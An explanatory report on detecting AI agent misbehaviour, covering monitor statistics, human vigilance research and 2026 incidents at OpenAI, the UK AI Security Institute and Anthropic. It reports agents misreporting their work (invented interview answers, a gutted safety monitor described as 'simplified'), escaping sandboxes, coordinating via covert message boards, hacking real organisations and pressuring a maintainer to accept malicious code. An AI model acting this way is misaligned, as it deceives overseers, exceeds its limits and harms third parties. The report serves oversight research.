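Weighing many steps together can help an overseer catch breaches even when no single step is revealing. In signal detection theory, d' measures how well an observer can tell a signal from noise, and it grows with the square root of the number of independent, equally strong clues. Suppose that each of 16 steps gives a weak clue with a d' of 0.5. At a false alarm rate of 2%, an overseer would catch 6% of breaches by reading one step, but 48% by weighing all 16 together, which gives a d' of 2. Real steps are rarely independent, so the gain will usually be smaller.

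Checking steps separately also multiplies false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000 will flag almost 10% of harmless runs that are 100 steps long. But a single forbidden action may be hard to spot in a long log, so overseers still need simple rules that block such actions.

Omissions are especially hard to detect from single steps. In an example from Transluce, an agent declared its code ready to merge without starting the review agents it was supposed to use. That message isn't suspicious by itself, so an overseer would have to check the entire transcript to know that the review never happened. This is partly why Transluce decided not to measure laziness in agents.

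There is encouraging but limited evidence that monitoring whole trajectories works in practice. OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which its long-running model had misbehaved, with a new monitor and other safeguards in place. These safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It published no hit rate or false alarm rate, and a replayed model does not always misbehave in the same way. OpenAI designed the first version of the monitor to be cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

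Abnormal behaviour sometimes extends beyond one run. Tang and colleagues found that a session had a 52% chance of containing a problem if the previous session on the same project had one, compared with 34% if it did not. An analyst who finds a breach should therefore check the agent's neighbouring runs and use a lower threshold for flagging them.

### Why a baseline is hard to set

An overseer needs a baseline to judge whether behaviour is abnormal. Gaube and colleagues list performance thresholds, legal standards and professional norms as possible benchmarks. An overseer can also use the agent's own past behaviour, which can reveal changes that may break no rule but still deserve a look, such as a sudden switch to a new supplier. However, this comparison may miss violations that have become routine, such as orders above the spending limit that agents place every day.

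An agent's behaviour varies with its tasks, so its past behaviour is a less reliable guide than that of a machine that repeats one task. Tang and colleagues found that broken constraints made up 49% of episodes when developers used agents through a command line, where they tend to delegate broader tasks, and 32% when they used them inside a code editor. A baseline that mixed the two settings would fit neither. The logistics firm can compare rerouting runs with other rerouting runs, and orders during a heatwave with orders during earlier heatwaves, but narrower comparisons leave fewer past runs to learn from.

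Agents' behaviour also changes over time. In Tang and colleagues' data, the overall rate of problems fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining problems. If an agent's behaviour slowly worsens while the firm recalculates its baseline every week, the worse behaviour will come to count as normal. The firm could instead keep a fixed set of test tasks and rerun them after every update.

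Common behaviour may also be unacceptable. More than a third of the public sessions in Transluce's study contained overselling, so software that looked only for rare behaviour might treat it as ordinary. Users' responses can make abnormal behaviour even harder to identify. One agent repeatedly overrode the protections on a project's main code, and the user just asked for more changes. Transluce could not tell whether the user had decided it was convenient to skip the usual process.

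Even experts with the full record disagree. Two researchers who independently labelled 100 of Tang and colleagues' episodes gave the same damage severity rating in 71% of cases and agreed on the cause in 65%. When an organisation measures its monitor's hit rate against human labels, some of the apparent errors are likely to be cases on which human experts would also disagree.

### Why an agent's own account needs independent records

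An agent's own report is weak evidence of what it did. Transluce distinguishes three forms of overselling: expressing certainty about something the agent could not check, leaving out errors from the run, and describing work it never did.

In one session, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned product and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time and wrote the answers into a file as the user's own decisions. The user then asked why there had been no questions and where the answers had come from. Another agent reading the file would have seen an orderly record and could have believed the user had made those decisions.

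A record is independent only if the agent cannot write or edit it. In Transluce's study, some agents wrote entries in execution logs that only other, independent agents were supposed to edit. At the logistics firm, an analyst should compare the agent's report with the supplier's confirmation, the bank's payment record and the warehouse's stock count. The software that passes the agent's requests to outside systems should keep its own log.

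False accounts from an AI system can also delay the response. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the data could not be restored.

Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work. This can reveal a breach, as when an agent notes that it should follow the required process and then skips it. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning left out what had influenced their answers. So although an agent's admission of a breach is strong evidence of one, innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

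### Indications and warning

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, propose that organisations use indications and warning, a method from intelligence work, to watch for loss of control over AI. They use "loss of control" to mean that an AI system has departed so far from its limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results.

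US analysts developed the method during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. They decided in advance which developments would suggest that an attack was coming, and then looked for evidence of them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call a behaviour to watch for an indicator, and documented evidence that it is happening an indication. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate
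- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to escape controls
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as gaining access to restricted tools or networks
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- drift, or a gradual decline in how well the system keeps to its intended behaviour.

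The indications then determine a warning level. Level 0 means there are no indications, and Level 1 means they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, concealment or measurable harm, and Level 5 applies when the means of control have failed.

Unauthorised resource acquisition is a good indicator to test the method on because it leaves traces outside the agent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list unusual permission requests, unexpected network connections, anomalous calls to other software and attempts to send data out. Suppose all five of the logistics firm's daily breaches are of this type, and 60% of them involve an unusual permission request. Suppose also that 1% of harmless runs involve one, perhaps because a new supplier's website requires a login. An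 alert on every such request would produce about 103 alerts a day, only three of them for actual breaches.

Requiring a second sign might help. If unexpected network connections were as common as permission requests in each kind of run, and occurred independently of them, alerting only on both signs would produce about three alerts a day. Nearly two-thirds would be real, but they would catch only 1.8 of the five breaches. However, a new supplier can easily cause both signs at once. If half of the harmless runs with a permission request also made a new connection, there would be about 52 alerts a day, of which 3.5% would be real. To tell these harmless runs from breaches, the analyst needs different evidence, such as a record that a planner had approved the supplier.

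The method meets part of this test. It specifies what the firm should record and recommends agreeing on a response in advance. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't report how often the signs occur in harmless runs, or any hit or false alarm rates. The signs they list for scheming would be harder to test, since they are mostly gaps and inconsistencies in the agent's reasoning.

The warning levels are less useful to an analyst because they describe AI in general more than one firm's agents, and they use words such as "sporadic" and "widespread" without numbers. For example, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the case of the deleted database isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2. But they also connect it with deception, self-preservation and scheming, and three indicators in a single case is one of the criteria for Level 4. They don't make clear whether meeting one criterion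 is enough.

They also acknowledge that loss of control may happen in ways that no indicator covers, that AI systems may act faster than people can respond, and that by Level 4 the systems involved may already be in use on a large scale.

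## How often do people miss misbehaviour, and why?

In experiments, people miss a large share of rare problems even when they have the training, the motivation and the evidence in front of them. This gives little support to the assumption behind the logistics firm's figures, that an analyst who opens a genuine alert will recognise the breach behind it. Psychologists found several of the reasons for these misses long before AI agents existed.

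### Attention fades within half an hour

In the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a laboratory version of the task called the Clock Test. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

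Many later experiments have confirmed this vigilance decrement, in which people miss more of the rare events they are watching for as time goes on. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In especially demanding tasks it can begin within a few minutes. Trying harder doesn't seem to prevent it. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that urging Mackworth's volunteers to be especially attentive had no effect. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline.

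Researchers still disagree about what changes in the watcher. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that people could tell signals from noise as well at the end of a watch as at the start, but had raised their threshold for reporting a signal. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity itself declined. Klein and Feltmate suggest that people may also stop paying attention for part of the time. At the logistics firm, a clearer rule about what to report might help an analyst whose threshold has risen, and who sees the strange order but decides it isn't worth reporting. It wouldn't help an analyst who never sees the order because their mind has drifted.

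These experiments apply best to someone watching a live log. Many people who work with agents never watch for that long. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, half of all turns lasted about 45 seconds or less, though by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Watching many agents at once may also affect people differently from watching one dial. The National Academies' chapter describes experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours. Their performance fell little or not at all, but they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, performance declined from the first signal.

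### Rare problems are easier to miss

An analyst reading a finished log has an advantage over the radar observer, because the log stays on the screen. Radiologists and airport screeners share this advantage, since, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, their images remain in view until they choose to move on. Their task is difficult because what they are looking for rarely appears. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it.

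Wolfe and colleagues ran the first experiments on how rarity affects this kind of search. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the effect in people looking for driving hazards, skin lesions and weapons in luggage. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that it also affects trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

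*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates at work of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners. Untrained people looking for rare targets in laboratories miss around 40% of them, so something besides rarity probably contributes to the baggage screeners' rate.

Haste is a poor explanation for why people miss rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised the detection of rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms.

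Two other explanations have better support. One is that people adjust their threshold for reporting a target to how often they expect to see one. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people looked for one slightly larger disk in a row of six. As the researchers made the larger disk more common, from 2% of trials to 36%, people reported it more often both when it was there and when it wasn't. The other explanation is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. The paper attributes most of the misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

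The logistics firm's analysts see breaches more often because of the monitor, since 2.2% of its alerts are real, compared with 0.05% of all runs. But 2.2% is still close to the rarest condition in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment. Suppose the analysts missed 30% of the real alerts, as those volunteers did. They would recognise about 3.2 of the 4.5 breaches that the monitor catches each day. The monitor misses another 0.5, so nearly two of the five daily breaches would get through. Reading a trajectory is very different from searching an image, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But the firm can't catch more than 90% of breaches through alerts, because that is the monitor's hit rate, and any real alerts the analysts miss reduce that share.

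### Relying on automation that usually works

The radar observers had only themselves to rely on. An overseer of AI agents watches a system that is usually right, which adds two problems, complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Complacency means checking an automated system too little. It appears when people must divide their attention between the automated task and others. Automation bias leads people to fail to act because the system gave no warning, or to follow its advice when the advice is wrong.

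Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not cure complacency, and neither training, instructions nor working in a team prevented automation bias. This gives some reason to doubt the Patriot soldiers who said their training had made them alert to automation bias. However, training that shows people their own mistakes may do more than a general warning. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, participants fixed nearly twice the share of hidden defects after they saw how their earlier solutions had done.

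An automated monitor is meant to catch misbehaviour that people miss, but it could also cause them to miss more. At the logistics firm, a planner who would once have queried a strange order may assume that the monitor has already cleared it. The firm would then miss some breaches that planners used to notice, and the monitor's hit rate would not reflect this.

People who hand a task to a machine also lose track of what is going on. Mitchell and colleagues connect the oversight of AI agents with the out-of-the-loop performance problem, which Endsley and Kiris described in 1995. Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

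The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the way automation is designed creates this difficulty. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Her examples come mostly from industrial plants. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions. After months of only monitoring, the same person may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from the correction. People take over only when something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but monitoring has given them little practice.

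The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An analyst just woken by an alert has had no such chance. OpenAI's 30-minute limit on investigating a critical alert before pausing looks sensible if a person needs about half an hour just to catch up.

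Two more of Bainbridge's points fit AI agents closely. A good automatic system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is beyond control. The logistics firm's agents might respond to a faulty stock count by moving goods in from other warehouses, so that nobody notices until several warehouses run short together. Also, if a computer considers more factors than a person can and decides faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, and the person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough, Bainbridge calls this an impossible task.

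Bainbridge argues from experience and earlier studies, and overstates one of them. She writes that people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, whereas Mackworth's volunteers became roughly 10% less accurate. Her argument about practice has held up better. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley judged that the original warnings still hold for AI and added new ones, such as that it is hard to see where an AI system's limits lie.

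### Developers and harmful code

In the experiment closest to real oversight of agents, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 107 developers who worked with frontier coding agents on one application for about five hours. The study used four agents, which the researchers had induced to add harmful code. The harmful code got into the application in 83 of the 88 sessions without an automated monitor (94%). In another 16 sessions, a monitor displayed a correct warning, but the code still got into the application in nine of them.

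The warning clearly helped, but it was far from enough. With so few sessions, the true failure rate after a correct warning could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. If the logistics firm's analysts ignored or dismissed alerts at the observed rate, they would act on only about two of the 4.5 genuine alerts they receive each day. They would probably do better, because reviewing alerts is their job, whereas the developers were trying to build an application.

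Interviews suggest how developers come to accept code they have not really checked. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. The developers did a good deal of oversight, setting limits before a run, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. But they aimed for efficient oversight and accepted that it would be imperfect. One shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues draw another from the same interviews, which was to take the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

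Both shortcuts work most of the time, which is why people adopt them, but neither offers much protection against harmful code. Tests mostly check that the application does what it should, and code can pass them while also doing something harmful. A plan describes only the work the agent intends to report, so it can leave harmful changes out.

Developers in the same interviews also felt distant from code they had not written, which made even simple faults harder to find, an example of the out-of-the-loop problem in office work. The interviews cannot show how often the shortcuts let harm through. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. Most of the developers were also very experienced, so other users may well check less.

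The 94% figure also does not measure how often agents add harmful code on their own, because the researchers caused the misbehaviour. It covers only one application, and the harm might have been easier to see in a different one. The code stayed out in only 12 of these 104 sessions, too few to establish what successful developers have in common. For the same reason, any link between developers' prior trust in agents and their failure to notice is tentative.

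Ordinary errors are easier to catch, but participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study still left 61% of the hidden defects in place.

### What people approve in everyday use

Data from ordinary use are more realistic than data from experiments, but they rarely show which approvals were mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

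A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, which a careful person would also approve. Even a planner who never made mistakes would approve 99.95% of the logistics firm's runs if asked to review every one.

Users treat plans very differently from permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. One likely reason is that users can judge a plan by what they want, whereas a permission request shows one technical command with little context. Users also see a plan once, at the start of a task, but can see dozens of permission requests. The contrast suggests that the same people can pay attention when the decision merits it. It doesn't show that they would spot a harmful plan, since people also reject harmless plans they don't want.

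Anthropic's test of 1,053 paid developers avoids this difficulty because the company knew which command was dangerous. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. This looks like a vigilance decrement, and fatigue probably explains some of the difference. But each developer saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had reached 50 requests may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

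At least in this same test, people seldom caught what an automated check missed. Anthropic's software let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the developers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both the software and a person would have blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the software alone.

Many users have stopped answering permission requests, so the question of how often they miss a dangerous one hardly applies to them. About half of the people who use Claude Code from a command line have written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

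Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with approval by software. This is the weakest of Anthropic's comparisons because users chose which mode to work in and may have used the two for different tasks, and because an AI model judged the harm. Anthropic published all these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval. It still recommends manual review of the agent's actions for major changes to live systems.

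### An auditor who was looking for sabotage

People do much better when finding misconduct is their only task. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of the audits that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and added two benign versions for comparison. An automated auditing agent placed the models in invented situations and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

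Bowman identified all five correctly. By the end of the audit, confidence that the model was trying to do harm was above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models.

In one transcript, a colleague asked a model to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory and crashing. The model emptied the lists of suspicious patterns that the monitor searched for, then reported that it had "simplified the risk detector" and that the service was fixed. The report was partly accurate, because the monitor needed very little memory once it had nothing to search for. But only someone who read the change itself could see that the monitor no longer worked.

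The auditing agent on its own exposed just one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two, and nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. But it left this evidence out of its overall report, and the average scores did not distinguish the saboteurs from the benign models, which also behaved erratically at times. Bowman found the evidence by going through the transcripts with the highest scores.

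Almost every condition that makes people miss things was absent here. Three of the five models were saboteurs, so the targets were common. Bowman knew that sabotage was possible, had no other work to finish, and could start with the most suspicious transcripts. The developers in Ye and colleagues' study had none of these advantages. Skill must also have mattered, but the contrast suggests that how an organisation arranges the work affects detection at least as much as its people's ability.

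The audit was a single game with a single expert, and tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. The saboteurs also sometimes stated their intentions outright, which made them easier to catch. Treutlein and colleagues expect that models whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. No single transcript would reveal the sabotage, so an auditor would have to compare the models' average performance across many tasks. A model that recognised the audit as a test could also behave well until it was over.

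The test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the benign models misbehaved more than production models do. Had the saboteurs been compared with production models instead, the auditing agent would have identified all three by itself.

### Does relying on agents weaken judgement?

All of these results describe people at one moment or over a few hours. Mitchell and colleagues claim that the problem also grows over the longer term because "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who hand work to AI systems get less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and questioning what they see, so they become worse at it. Theirs is a position paper with no new data, so the strength of the claim depends on the studies the paper cites.

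Some of those studies, including Endsley and Kiris's experiment, give good evidence about what happens while the automation is running. But people who lose track of a situation can recover once they have had time to study it, so doing badly in the first minutes after a failure doesn't show a lasting decline in their judgement.

The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study from several medical centres suggesting that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies may have lost skill. It is the most relevant of their sources, because it concerns experts whose job is to notice abnormalities, but it was observational, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. They also cite recordings of brain activity that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This may only mean that these people were doing less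 of the work at the time, and writing an essay is very different from monitoring an agent. The other sources include accounts by individual programmers and doctors of how hard it had become to stay engaged. These are believable, but they come from people who chose to write about the problem.

Most of this research is about people who use AI to do a task, not people whose job is to oversee it, and the two groups' skills could develop differently. A planner who stops placing orders may forget how to judge one, while an analyst who reads agents' logs every day may get better at spotting their typical failures. The little evidence on experience with agents is inconclusive. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people fixed. Anthropic's experienced users interrupt their agents more often than newcomers do, which is hard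 to explain by a simple decline in attention. Both findings come from comparing different people, though, rather than following the same people over time.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and the user has to keep up with a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to learn how they behave. These are good reasons to think that adapting will be harder, but they don't establish that people will fail to adapt.

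Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem on their own, because people rarely study explanations in detail and may trust a system more just because it offers one. This fits the results of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, where people who used the new interface were overconfident. It is a fair argument against relying on tools alone, and they accept that better tools are part of the answer.

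Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor oversight could make future agents harder to oversee. AI companies use people's approval both to train models and to evaluate them, and a tired overseer tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. If a company counts those approvals as successes, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and leave out awkward details. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and support it with research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. Whether or not they are right, the logistics firm should not treat a high approval rate as evidence that its agents' orders are correct.

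The paper's main claim, that overseers of AI agents suffer a lasting decline in their ability to catch errors, is plausible but unproven, because none of its evidence tests the claim directly. To do that, researchers would have to give the same overseers comparable sets of runs with known errors over a year or more, and compare those who leave all the work to agents with those who still do some of it by hand.

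The case is stronger for people who never learned the work. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that the first automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. This would be a problem even if nobody's skills declined. The firm's present planners ordered stock by hand for years and know what a normal order looks like, but their successors may only have approved orders that an agent proposed. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace that experience, because people understand and remember such knowledge mainly by using it.

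## What do real incidents show about noticing and stopping agents?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed a series of control incidents. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that it was not instructed to take and that breach the limits on its task or its oversight. Participants in experiments usually deal with one agent or one alert, but in these incidents the warning signs sometimes reached different teams over several weeks, and somebody had to connect them.

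### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents work in sandboxes, isolated environments that should keep them off the internet, and get software packages from a shared internal store. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents used this store to exchange messages and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in an attempt to pass the test without solving it as intended.

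The message board began in training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note in the store asking for it. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say how the team interpreted this or whether it told anyone else.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged something inside the research network that was scanning for open connections. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. They had apparently not discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before.

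OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons. They may have taken signs of hacking for ordinary behaviour because ExploitGym asks agents to hack. An overseer who expects hacking can easily miss that an agent has left its assigned target and started attacking the system around it.

The agents' traffic then overloaded the store, which went down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents controlled the store. They took the store offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

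The fix was quick, but it only repaired the software and did not change the agents' behaviour. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet by another route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Two groups of staff had already seen the first board, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not known about it or understood why it mattered.

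The new board grew quickly. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report mentions no alert about any of this at the time. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended then.

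On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a security incident. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that led it to its own agents. The alert was about later activity inside OpenAI's systems that had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to other systems, and took control of a machine that ran the secrets store. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were probably investigating the same incident.

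Shutting everything down took longer still. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

METR's investigation is independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of how OpenAI's staff responded. It mostly covered 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of who saw the earlier signals comes from OpenAI alone. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices, and it left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it notes otherwise. METR also says its wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its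 findings.

### An alert and a shutdown within an hour

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity test 122 times on seven models (*Incident Report*, 2026). In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

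The activity began on 25 July, and nobody at AISI noticed it until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity and soon found the malicious code. AISI ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

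AISI's staff faced an easier decision than OpenAI's on-call staff had on 27 June. The people who read the log were running the test, so they knew what belonged in it. The agent had targeted a real project in public, which was hard to mistake for part of the exercise. OpenAI had also disclosed its incident a week earlier, which probably made AISI's staff quicker to believe what they saw.

Luck played a part in noticing the activity. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which made connections to public websites normal. This agent stood out because it used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. An agent with an ordinary connection might have gone on for longer. AISI had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran, and admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

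A human maintainer, not AISI's staff, spotted the malicious code and kept it out of the project. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In another instance, a member of the public who suspected the agent's code opened it in a secure environment, where it could do no damage. Neither person's job included overseeing AISI's agents, and AISI accepts that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

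### Incidents that nobody noticed at the time

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. On 23 July, it began checking 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models looking for a fictional target had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

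According to their instructions, the models had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that this was false. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them, and the company had not yet managed to reach the third.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. Finding such rare cases by reading logs at random would be impractical, so Anthropic relied on an automated search. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of logs containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had an AI model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

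Each run in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a check every few hours might have caught some of them while there was still time to intervene. In one incident, the model stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so an organisation should not count on an agent to stop itself.

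On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed another group of cases, which it considers much less serious. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, models submitted real online forms, used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, and reached public data that normally costs money. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes a White House statement that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. These press accounts do not give start dates for most of the cases, so they do not show how long those cases went unnoticed.

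The exception is a false tip about an unsolved murder that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, while it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but did not ban submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on 7 October.

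### Comparing the delays

In the table below, the delay is the time from when the behaviour started until someone at the organisation running the agents noticed it.

| Case | First signal | Who saw it | Delay | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late May | Agents' messages and forbidden internet access | An internal team | 2 weeks from the first message | None recorded | Agents kept using the board |
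| OpenAI, 27 June | Alert about network scanning | On-call responders | About 1 day after agents took control of the store | Let the test run | Store went down a week later |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Outage and alert | Incident responders | 9 days after agents took control of the store | Repair the store and resume tests | Agents back online on 8 July |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity | Incident responders | 8 days after the Hugging Face break-in began | Start stopping tests after 5.5 hours | Link to Hugging Face found on 20 July |
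| AISI, 28 July | Alert about Tor traffic | Security team | 3 days | End all runs within an hour | No real-world harm found |
| Anthropic, three incidents | Review of old logs | Anthropic's reviewers | About 3 months for the earliest | Stop all cybersecurity tests the same day | Three organisations already breached |
| Anthropic, January incident | Logs gathered for METR | Anthropic's staff | About 7 months | Search far more logs | No other case as serious |
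| Anthropic, police tip | Later internal review | Anthropic's staff | 72 days | Tell the police 9 days later | Spam filter had already caught the tip |

The shortest delays followed alerts from general security tools, which detect activity such as scanning and odd network traffic. Delays were longest when no tool was monitoring the agent or when nothing it did would trigger an alert. For example, a form that an agent submits to a public website looks like any other submission.

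METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Such a list can include only incidents that somebody found, and well-hidden ones are less likely to be found, so typical delays may be longer than in the known cases.

### Failures to see, to understand and to act

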